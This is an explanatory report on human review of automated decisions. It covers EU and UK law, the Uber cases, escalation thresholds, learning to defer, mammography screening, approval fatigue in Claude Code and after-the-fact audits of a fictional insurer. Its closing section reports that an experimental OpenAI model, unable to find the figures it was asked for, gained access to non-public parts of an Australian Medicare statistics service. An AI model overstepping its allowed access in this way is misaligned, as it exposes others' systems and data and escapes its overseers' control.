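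The SCHUFA ruling removed another possible defence by treating a credit score as a decision in itself. Rijo points out that this brought credit agencies, as well as lenders, within Article 22. If an insurer's reviewers nearly always followed fraud scores bought from a supplier, producing a score might also count as a decision, even if a reviewer had signed every denial.

How often staff agree with a score is a poor measure of how much a lender or an insurer relies on it, because even a perfect reviewer at the fictional insurer would agree often enough to look heavily dependent. A better test is what staff do when the score is wrong, but a court can apply it only if someone has worked out which scores were wrong.

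### Uber's two-person team

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The court had to decide whether some human reviewers had done enough. In one case, Uber had accused four drivers of fraud and permanently closed their accounts.

According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber described a procedure in which software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its risk team then took the decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts and circumstances beyond the software's information to confirm or rule out fraud. EU Law Analysis (2021) reported that Uber had already pointed to this team in the lower court, which had accepted that people were taking the decisions.

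The appeal court disagreed in the case of three of the four drivers, holding that Uber had breached Article 22. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that staff had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the team worked in Kraków and that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which staff had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently. Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court's conclusion that the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act".

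The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account. The court thought this made it plausible enough that a person had really intervened. An interview shows that somebody listened, although the interviewer may have had no power to keep the account open. As evidence, it is better than an internal protocol in one respect, because the driver knows whether it took place.

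Requiring two signatures did not help Uber. The Kraków staff may have studied every file carefully, but Uber could not show that they had, and the court did not accept a description of the procedure as a substitute. This seems right, because if a written protocol were enough, any company could escape Article 22 by writing one.

The rulings also covered much smaller decisions than closing an account, including assigning rides and calculating prices and "fraud probability scores", according to a report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. The Amsterdam court thus treated some scores as automated decisions eight months before the CJEU did so in the SCHUFA case.

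### A reviewer can cost people an explanation

The drivers also wanted to know how the software worked. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but the companies replied that this information was a trade secret. The court ruled that this did not justify a complete refusal. It required the companies to disclose the factors behind the decisions and the weight of each at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not complied for two drivers, and the drivers' union ADCU said the resulting penalties came to €584,000. The CJEU similarly ruled in 2025 that a company must put a trade secret claim before the competent authority or court and cannot simply use it to refuse an answer.

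The court limited this right to solely automated decisions, which Metikoš (2023) considers a serious drawback in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three rulings. If a human formally takes the decision but an algorithm played a crucial part in it, the person affected may have no right under this provision to learn how the algorithm works. Metikoš thinks the wording of the GDPR allows a broader reading, and prefers the reading of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

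On the Amsterdam court's reading, a driver whose reviewer did nothing has a right to an explanation of the software, but a conscientious review removes that right. A driver with a conscientious reviewer is probably still better off, since the reviewer may have prevented a mistake and can give her own reasons. But those reasons may depend on a fraud score that she can't explain. The reading also gives a company that would rather not explain its software an incentive to add a human reviewer.

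### The €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, reports that Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers and had not told them enough about this. Its systems temporarily deactivated accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the summary.

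The fine gives little indication of how thorough a review has to be, because the Dutch authority found that nobody had been involved at all. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the investigation, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Article 22 puts this in the same category as the work of the team that the Amsterdam court had examined and found symbolic.

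Uber disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never made them permanent without human review. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

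Prior review matters even for brief suspensions, because if a person reviews a suspension the next day and lifts it, the driver has still lost a day's income. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". However, a driver who really is defrauding passengers can continue to do so while the case waits for review.

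In the Amsterdam cases and in this one, the company had to answer. Nobody asked the staff in Kraków to justify themselves to a court. Their conduct was evidence of what kind of decision Uber had taken, and it was up to Uber to decide whether they owed anyone inside the company an explanation.

### The British criteria

The UK has loosened the rule but defined the reviewer's role more closely. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may generally take significant decisions this way if they provide safeguards, though restrictions remain for sensitive data. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention.

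The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, set out what it considers meaningful in draft guidance of March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
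- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

A person has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision to anyone, while that person can still change it. Merely typing in the data does not count, nor does designing the system, which happens long before any particular decision.

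The ICO wants reviewers to meet the criteria for every decision, and says that ad hoc spot checks are not sufficient because some decisions would go unchecked. If the fictional insurer's staff examined only 1,000 of the 10,000 claims beforehand, the other 9,000 would be solely automated. By the same reasoning, if a reviewer reads claims carefully on Monday but clicks through the queue on Friday, Friday's decisions are solely automated, even though the procedure is the same on both days.

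The insurer reviews all 10,000 claims, so it meets the requirement on timing, and its reviewers have the authority to overturn proposals. It less clearly meets the last criterion, because a reviewer with 101 seconds may consider everything on the screen and still miss most of the relevant data in the file. None of the criteria sets a minimum time, so the ICO would have to judge each case individually.

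One example in the ICO's guidance suggests that meaningful involvement might not require much. An employer's clocking-in system flags a worker for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, although the manager doesn't have to speak to the worker, who may have had a good reason for being late. The Amsterdam court, by contrast, gave weight to the fact that Uber had not contacted three of its drivers. However, a warning is less serious than losing one's income, and an example in guidance can't include every detail.

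The guidance also excludes systems that only apply a rule a person has already set, such as a list of the payment cards a shop accepts. This exclusion might cover Cigna's system if, as the company says, it only matched codes. The ICO would then treat the decision as one people made when they wrote the rule. A patient could not then rely on the safeguards for automated decisions, even though nobody had looked at her claim for more than a moment.

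These criteria may change, because the guidance was still a draft when the ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026. Anyone relying on the exact wording should check whether the final version has been published.

### Who thinks their reviewers are meaningful

Many organisations believe that their reviewers already keep them outside these rules. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a 2024 government survey in which only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making. The figure was 10% among large firms. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", and infers that the true figure is low because many systems retain some human involvement.

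The ICO's own work on recruitment gives a reason to doubt this. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers for a report and drew on earlier audits of suppliers of recruitment tools. Many employers called their tools decision support, but the ICO found that the tools were often making the decisions in practice, without meaningful human involvement. If firms in other industries make the same mistake, the 1% is too low. Another survey in the impact assessment found that 84% of organisations using AI say they check its outputs, but this figure is also self-reported.

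In the EU, a company whose reviewers don't really assess the decisions breaks the law unless one of the exceptions applies. In the UK, it can usually continue, but it must give people the safeguards. A company that thinks its reviewers are making the decisions is unlikely to have done so.

The ICO tells organisations to record how the person was involved. The fictional insurer stores a name and a time, which proves only that a reviewer handled the claim. A more useful record would include which documents she opened, how long she spent on them, and what she changed and why. It would help a careful reviewer whom the insurer later tried to blame, but it could also count against the insurer by showing that she never had time to do the job. ProPublica's figure of 1.2 seconds, for example, came from Cigna's own documents.

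## Escalation of exceptions to a person

Under prior review, the fictional insurer's staff spend most of their time on proposals that were already correct. Exception-based escalation is meant to save that time by sending staff only the claims that a rule, a score or an alarm has picked out. Reviewers then have much more time for each claim. But thousands of other decisions go out unread, and it is less obvious who should answer if one of them is wrong.

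### How a case reaches a person

A fixed rule is the simplest way to choose which cases to escalate. The insurer might escalate every claim above €10,000, or every claim from a recently bereaved customer. Anyone can check afterwards whether the system followed the rule. However, the rule ignores how difficult a claim is, so a reviewer may receive a simple claim for €12,000 while a confusing one for €900 is decided without review.

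A confidence threshold is meant to find the difficult claims. The AI system estimates how likely each of its proposals is to be right, and escalates any whose estimate is below a chosen figure, such as 90%.

A person can also step in because of an alarm. A team leader might notice that denials for flood damage have doubled since Monday, or software might detect the change and alert her. By then some denials will already have gone out. An alarm also has to measure the right thing. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, warns that a model's performance can decline while routine measures, such as processor and memory use, look normal. It also found that the monitoring methods it reviewed rarely connect a warning to a person accountable for acting on it.

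Some escalation rules are too vague to follow. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, give the example "complex cases go to a human", which doesn't specify what counts as complex or what the human should work out. They prefer a rule that escalates a case when the system cannot reliably identify what kind of help the customer needs. The reviewer then knows which question to answer, and an investigator can check whether she answered it.

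### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published guidance in January 2026 for organisations that use AI agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends defining checkpoints at which an agent must get a person's approval, and suggests four kinds:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may create liability.
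- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment.
- Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Actions that the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Most of these are fixed rules, while the checkpoint for unusual behaviour works more like an alarm. Read literally, the list would send all of the insurer's claims to a person, because every claim ends in a payment or a letter. IMDA does not seem to intend this, since it calls continuous human oversight of all agents' work impractical at scale. It also describes letting an agent work with approval only for critical steps, such as payments above a set amount, which the insurer would still have to choose.

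IMDA also recommends keeping requests for approval short and clear, without long logs or raw data. The person can approve or reject a simple action, but for something more complex, such as an agent's plan, IMDA suggests letting them edit it.

### Chow's rule

The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 how to set a confidence threshold. The system should escalate a case when the expected loss from a machine error exceeds the cost of a review. If *e* is the probability that the proposal is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *R* the cost of a review, this means *e* × *L* > *R*, or equivalently *e* > *R*/*L*.

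Suppose a review takes 16.8 minutes and the reviewer costs €30 an hour, so each review costs €8.40. If a wrong decision costs €420 on average, the threshold for review is a 2% chance of error (€8.40 divided by €420). A proposal with a 1% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of €4.20, less than the cost of checking it, so the system should go ahead. At 5% the expected loss is €21, so a person should review the proposal.

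Researchers usually set the loss from an error at 1 and call the cost of a review *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a choice between two answers, such as paying or denying a claim. If *p* is the probability that the claim is valid, the system pays when *p* is above 1 − *c*, denies when *p* is below *c*, and escalates everything in between. With *c* = 0.2, it pays above 80% and denies below 20%. Scores of 88% and 96% both lead to payment, so the score doesn't have to be exact as long as it puts each claim on the right side of each threshold.

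*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) has a version of the rule in which the cost of a review can vary from case to case. If a claim has documents in several languages and takes three times as long to review, its threshold rises from 2% to 6%. The system would then decide some of these claims by itself even though its predictions for them are less certain, which is efficient but may seem unfair to the claimants.

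The €420 involves a bigger judgement about whose losses count. The insurer loses money on a wrong payment, but a wrong denial leaves the policyholder to pay for her own kitchen and saves the insurer money, at least until she complains. An insurer that counted only its own losses would have little reason to let anyone check its denials. To take the policyholder's losses into account, it could set a stricter threshold for denials than for payments. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues proposed separate thresholds for different answers, though they did so to cope with inaccurate probabilities.

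An organisation can also start from the number of cases its staff can handle. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method by Pietraszek that minimises costs while keeping the share of escalated cases below a limit. The fictional insurer has set a limit of 1,000 claims a week for its eight reviewers. Suppose the decision on the least risky claim they review has a 10% chance of being wrong. By leaving slightly safer claims unreviewed, the insurer is acting as if a wrong decision costs no more than €84, because 10% of €84 is €8.40, the cost of a review. Whoever set the limit may not have realised that it implies this figure. If a wrong decision actually costs €420, the insurer should pay for more reviews.

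### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assumes that a review has a fixed cost and always gives the correct decision. If the insurer's reviewers catch only 80% of the errors in the claims they review, a review removes only 80% of the expected loss, and the threshold for review rises from 2% to 2.5%. This correction still assumes that reviewers are equally good at every kind of claim.

A method called learning to defer does not make that assumption. The software learns from past cases, using the correct answer and a human expert's decision for each. It then estimates how likely the machine and the human each are to be wrong about a new case, and passes the case to the human if the human's advantage is worth the cost of a review. With the insurer's figures, the reviewer's chance of error has to be more than two percentage points lower than the machine's to justify a review.

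| Claim | Machine's chance of error | Reviewer's chance of error | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burst pipe | 1% | 1% | Automatic | Automatic |
| Disputed repair estimate | 30% | 5% | Escalate | Escalate |
| Possible forged invoice | 30% | 40% | Escalate | Automatic |

Chow's rule escalates the possible forgery because the machine is unsure, whereas learning to defer leaves it to the machine because the reviewers are worse at spotting forgeries. The second option is better, but the machine's decision still has a 30% chance of being wrong. An insurer that saw these figures should probably look for someone who knows about forged invoices.

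*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) presents a method for choosing among several experts. The method estimates how likely each answer is and how useful each expert would be. It needs past cases with the experts' answers attached, and does not cover missing answers or experts who change or are unavailable. These limits would matter at the insurer. Once it starts escalating claims, it collects human decisions only for those claims, so it learns nothing new about how reviewers would handle the rest. Its reviewers may also perform better on Monday morning than on Friday afternoon. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts whose performance changes, and cites an experiment on fatigue in drivers of partly automated cars.

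The multi-expert paper also lists unclear accountability among the risks of such systems. One reason is that a reviewer may never learn that the software withheld a claim from her because it predicted she would be wrong. She can't challenge that prediction, and she can hardly answer for the claim.

### The insurer's 1,000 escalated claims

Suppose the 1,000 claims the insurer escalates contain 300 of the week's 500 errors. The same eight reviewers now have 16.8 minutes for each claim, enough to read most of the file, and they catch 80% of the errors in those claims. The table compares this with prior review.

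| Each week | Prior review | Escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a person examines | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Minutes per claim | 1.68 | 16.8 |
| Errors in those claims | 500 | 300 |
| Errors corrected | 200 | 240 |
| Wrong decisions a person signed | 300 | 60 |
| Wrong decisions no person saw | 0 | 200 |
| Total wrong decisions | 300 | 260 |

The number of wrong decisions falls by only 40, from 3% of all claims to 2.6%. The larger change is that 200 of the 260 now come from claims that nobody examined, whereas under prior review every wrong decision had a named reviewer. The ICO's draft guidance treats decisions on unexamined claims as solely automated.

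The improvement depends on how well the score sorts the claims. If it were no better than chance, the 1,000 escalated claims would contain about 50 errors. The reviewers would correct 40 of them and leave 460 wrong decisions, far more than under prior review. To match prior review, the escalated claims must contain at least 250 errors, or half of all errors. Even perfect reviewers would miss the 200 errors in claims that aren't escalated.

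Escalation has two advantages that the table doesn't show. First, reviewers see fewer correct proposals, so they have fewer chances to overturn one wrongly. If they did so 1% of the time, they would add 7 errors a week, compared with 95 under prior review. Second, a reviewer who approves everything without reading is easier to spot, because a perfect reviewer would overturn 30% of the proposals they see, compared with 5% under prior review.

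Reviewers who see only unusual claims may also gradually forget what an ordinary one looks like. Mitchell and colleagues cite the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need when they have to intervene.

### Mammograms with one reader or two

A large Swedish trial, MASAI, has tested whether an AI score can direct human attention well. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 10 went to two radiologists and the others to one, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the software also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists.

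*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it.

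Lund University presented this as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. The counts are right, but the difference could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and the screening met that standard.

Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44.2%.

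The trial tested the scores and the marks on the images together, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the way it allocated readers. Unlike the insurer, the trial had a person review every case. A radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores, so for any cancer that screening missed, at least one person can explain what they saw. MASAI is good evidence for giving riskier cases more human attention, but much weaker evidence for leaving the remaining cases without human review.

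### Who answers for the 200

The reviewers have the least to explain, because they did not see the 200 claims, could not have asked to see them, and had no say in which claims they received. They might still have a duty to report patterns. If a reviewer notices that several escalated denials relied on an exclusion the insurer had withdrawn, she should tell someone, because the claims she doesn't see may have the same fault.

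Suppose a risk manager set the threshold. He never saw the claims either, but he decided which ones nobody would read. In Baum and Laux's terms, he set limits in advance, so he answers for whether those limits are adequate. He can't say why the system denied a particular claim, but he should be able to say why claims like it went unread, how many errors he expected among them, and what it would have cost to catch more. If he had no estimate of the errors, he was guessing when he chose the threshold. Across the 9,000 claims, an error rate of 2.2% produces about 200 wrong decisions a week.

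He may not have had much choice, though. If the head of claims told him that the team could handle at most 1,000 claims, that limit determined the threshold. The head of claims owns the process, and so has to explain why the insurer employed only eight reviewers and accepted about 200 unseen errors a week as a result. IMDA similarly lists escalation processes among the responsibilities of an organisation's leaders, such as board members and heads of department.

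The May 2026 version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes how the professional services firm PwC Singapore uses AI agents to draft sections of internal reports. One team designs and monitors the software, another advises on risks, and the people who use the drafts check them. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring appropriate human oversight. Because a person approves every draft, the owner doesn't have to answer for drafts that nobody read. At the insurer, answering for output that nobody had checked would be the hardest part of the owner's job.

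The supplier has to answer for whether the score is as accurate as it claimed. If the software gives 1,000 proposals a 98% chance of being right, about 980 of them should be right. If only 900 are, the risk manager chose his threshold using bad information, and the supplier has to explain why. If the score was accurate but the insurer set the threshold too loosely, the supplier has much less to answer for. IMDA advises organisations to cover performance guarantees in their contracts with suppliers, which would help to show whether the problem was the score or the threshold.

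The best arrangement is probably that the head of claims answers to the operations director for the total of 200 errors, the risk manager answers to the head of claims for the threshold, and the supplier answers to the insurer for the score. For this to work, the insurer has to record the threshold as a decision, with the approver's name, the reasons, the expected errors and a review date. Otherwise the threshold may be just a number in a settings file, and someone could loosen it slightly and release hundreds more claims unread without changing any written policy.

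None of this explains why the policyholder's own claim was denied. If nobody read her claim before it was denied, the first person to read it may be the one who handles her complaint.

### A confident error

In the flooded kitchen case, the AI system used last year's list of exclusions. Suppose the list excluded flood damage, and the system gave its denial a 99% chance of being right. This estimate was reasonable given the list, but the list was wrong. A threshold that escalates any proposal with more than a 2% chance of error would let the denial go out without review. A threshold strict enough to catch it would send reviewers nearly every proposal.

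Chow's rule gives the best possible results only if the estimated probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* calls impossible in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off.

Better software does not necessarily solve the problem, because it may improve only on the cancers that radiologists already find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography system on past screening examinations. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers, the ones screening had not found, that got this score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. Under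 MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have gone to a single radiologist. Some may not have been visible at the time, so a second reader might not have caught them all.

The risk manager can fairly say that no sensible threshold would have caught the denial of the kitchen claim, but other safeguards could have. A fixed rule could have escalated every denial based on a recently changed exclusion, an alarm could have reported a jump in flood denials, and a regular check of some unflagged claims might have found the fault within days. If the risk manager's job was only to choose the threshold, the head of claims, who relied on the confidence score alone, is mainly responsible for the missing safeguards. The analyst who loaded the wrong list is still to blame for that error.

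The supplier's responsibility depends on what it told the insurer. A score of 99% can mean that the denial is almost certainly right, provided that the list of exclusions is current, and a supplier that explained this has met its responsibility. If the supplier sold the score as the chance that a customer gets the right decision, it promised something the software could not measure.

### A veto window that lapses

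Suppose the insurer responds by holding the other 9,000 decisions for a day, during which a team leader can stop any of them. If she does nothing, they take effect. The insurer can now say truthfully that a person could have stopped any decision. But even if the team leader spent her whole 35-hour week reviewing these decisions, she would have 14 seconds for each.

Baum and Laux argue that deliberately leaving a decision alone can be a form of oversight. If a person is watching and would have stopped a bad decision, her silence is evidence about the decision, even though it has no effect on it. The team leader's silence is very weak evidence, because with 14 seconds per claim she would have missed most of the bad decisions. When a decision she didn't stop turns out to be wrong, she should answer for it if she opened the file and misjudged it, or if she never looked at the queue. If she was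 working through the queue as fast as she could, the head of claims is more responsible, for giving one person 9,000 decisions.

In its May version, IMDA recommends that the system refuse an action by default when an agent needs approval and nobody can be reached. At the insurer, this would mean holding a letter back, not denying the claim. The default would work if the team leader were off sick, because the decisions would wait for her. It would not help if she were at her desk and overwhelmed, because the software would not detect a problem. The insurer could release only the decisions she confirms, but that would be prior review again, with one reviewer instead of eight.

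### From approving each step to interrupting

People who use AI agents to write software choose between these arrangements every day. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that about 20% of new users' sessions ran with every action approved automatically, rising to more than 40% as users gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

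Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and notes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The figures fit both readings. Users who approve every step have little need to interrupt, so interruptions would rise once they stopped doing so, even if they were paying less attention overall.

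Agents can also escalate on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Like a confidence threshold, this kind of escalation can miss cases where the agent is confident but wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Approving each step may not have been much of a safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. The likely cause is what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to requests after approving many of them. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the 97% doesn't prove that users were careless.

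An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode would hardly have helped, because they stopped only six commands that auto mode allowed.

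The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and the company running the experiment was about to make auto mode the default. But the gap is too large for these points to fully explain. The decline over a session is also what we would expect if people were getting used to pressing "approve".

By contrast, the same users rejected 39% of plans when Claude presented whole plans for approval. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But the difference fits the argument for escalation that people are more likely to use their judgement on a few substantial questions than on hundreds of trivial ones.

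In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans. The automated check lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. In the experiment, the check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and a user in auto mode would not have been asked about those 116. For users who never change the setting, the supplier has in effect chosen what a person gets to see. Employers also have a choice to answer for, because their administrators can turn auto mode off for all staff.

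## Audit after decisions have taken effect

Under after-the-fact audit, the fictional insurer's system would send out all 10,000 payments and denials each week, and the eight reviewers would then look for mistakes. Policyholders with valid claims would get their money sooner, and no queue would build up when a reviewer was ill. But every mistake would reach a policyholder before anyone had looked for it. The ICO's draft guidance would treat all 10,000 decisions as solely automated.

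### Four activities called audit

An organisation that promises to "audit its AI" could mean any of four activities. At the insurer, they might work like this:

| Activity | Who starts it | What it can reverse | Who reports to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of decisions | The insurer, on a schedule | The sampled decisions, if the auditors may reopen them | The auditors to the operations director |
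| Review of aggregate patterns | The risk manager, on a schedule or after an alarm | Nothing directly, though it can change how the system decides future claims | The risk manager to the head of claims |
| Investigation after harm | The board or a regulator | Whatever the investigators' powers allow, which may be nothing | The investigators to whoever appointed them |
| Appeal | The policyholder | The decision on her own claim | The insurer to the policyholder, then to an ombudsman or a court |

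In a random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection, so the auditors can draw conclusions about the decisions they didn't read. A review of patterns uses totals, such as the share of flood claims the system denied in each region. It covers every claim, but a worrying total doesn't show which decisions were wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that people who review only aggregate performance are late to notice harm to individuals. Staff who handle single cases can help reviewers notice it sooner. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who overrides an AI system's inaccurate output and also reports the pattern to the people who oversee the whole system.

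An investigation starts from a known harm, so it can explain one failure in depth but may not establish how common such failures are. An appeal is the only one of the four that the affected person controls. It is also the closest to accountability in Bovens's sense, because the insurer has to justify its decision to someone who can question it, and a court can order the insurer to pay.

Sampling is a form of internal control, and it creates accountability only when someone has to explain the results. If the auditors find 20 errors, the head of claims should have to explain them to the operations director. The auditors answer for drawing the sample fairly and judging it competently.

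### What a sample of 400 claims can reveal

In 16,800 minutes, the reviewers could spend 42 minutes on each of 400 claims, long enough to read the whole file. Those claims are a random 4% of the total, so they should contain about 4% of the errors, or 20 of the 500. Even if the reviewers catch all 20 and the insurer corrects them, about 480 wrong decisions remain, compared with 300 in total under prior review and 260 under escalation. With the same eight people, sampling is by far the least effective of the three at correcting individual decisions.

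Audit is much better for measuring errors. Under prior review, reviewers who correct 200 errors cannot know that they missed another 300. Auditors who find 20 errors in a sample of 400 claims can estimate an error rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 7%. Four weeks of samples would narrow this to about 4% to 6%. An insurer that escalates some claims could also sample the rest, so that the risk manager could check whether his threshold lets through as many errors as he expected.

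Rare faults are harder to find. Suppose last year's list of exclusions causes ten wrong denials a week, including the one for the flooded kitchen. Each has a 96% chance of staying out of the sample. The chance that all ten stay out is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, so the auditors have about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one that week. If the fault continues, they find the first case after three weeks on average, when about 30 policyholders have been wrongly denied.

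The auditors would need to sample about 2,600 claims to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case in the first week. They would then have six and a half minutes for each claim, and would probably miss more of the errors in the claims they examined. They could instead sample denials more heavily. If 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions are denials, the auditors could examine 200 denials and 200 payments. This would raise their chance of seeing at least one of the ten bad denials to about 89% without any extra work. However, they would be less likely to notice a rare fault in payments, and would have to weight the two groups to estimate the overall error rate.

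An auditor who comes across the kitchen claim still has to recognise that the denial was wrong. She has time to read the policy and would see that it covers flood damage. If she only compares the denial with the system's list of exclusions, she will agree with it, as the reviewer did under prior review.

### Correcting the process or the decision

According to Baum and Laux, later review corrects the process that produces decisions, not the decision already made. An auditor who reads a flood claim denial a week after it went out can have the system's settings changed or its model retrained, but that helps only with future claims.

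This is clearly true of decisions that nobody can undo. If an employer discovers that its software wrongly rejected an applicant, someone else may already have the job. But an insurer can pay a claim in March that it denied in February, and an auditor who reopens the file seems to be correcting the decision itself.

Baum and Laux could answer that reopening a claim is a second decision. February's denial took effect, and the policyholder spent a month without her money. In March somebody makes a new decision, and the auditor may even be a gate in it if the insurer can't pay without her signature. Baum and Laux could also say that the process lasts until the insurer finally settles the claim, so the auditor has intervened before the outcome. Their account allows both answers because it makes a person's role depend on where the process begins and ends. The first seems better for accountability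 because the insurer must still explain February's denial, even after it has paid.

Their point is therefore right about what happens by default, because reopening a decision is an extra step that somebody needs the authority to take. If the insurer asks its auditors only for an error rate, they could report "5%" while the people in the sample whose claims were wrongly denied remain unpaid. The insurer would then know that it owed them money, which is harder to defend than not having looked. This gives an insurer that would rather not pay a reason to check fewer claims or ask only for totals.

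### Looking back at similar cases

In a look-back, auditors start from one error and search for other decisions with the same cause. Suppose an auditor finds the kitchen claim after three weeks and traces the denial to the old list. In that time the system has denied 600 claims under an exclusion, and 30 of those denials were wrong because of the old list. Three weekly random samples of 400 claims would contain only one or two of the 30 wrong denials.

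Reading all 600 files at 42 minutes each would take 420 hours, or a week and a half of the whole team's time. The insurer could instead rerun the 600 claims through the system with the current list and read only those whose outcome changes. If that identifies the right 30, reading them takes 21 hours, and the insurer can pay people who never complained.

The search finds only errors with the known cause. The auditors would still depend on sampling to learn about the 490 errors each week that had other causes. The insurer must also be able to tell which list the system used for each claim.

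### The Medicare portal breach

While reviewing past activity, OpenAI found that an experimental model had breached an Australian government website in 2026. The AI system acted first and people checked later, although it was not deciding anyone's claim. During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI had asked the model to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account. The model had difficulty finding the figures and gained access to non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

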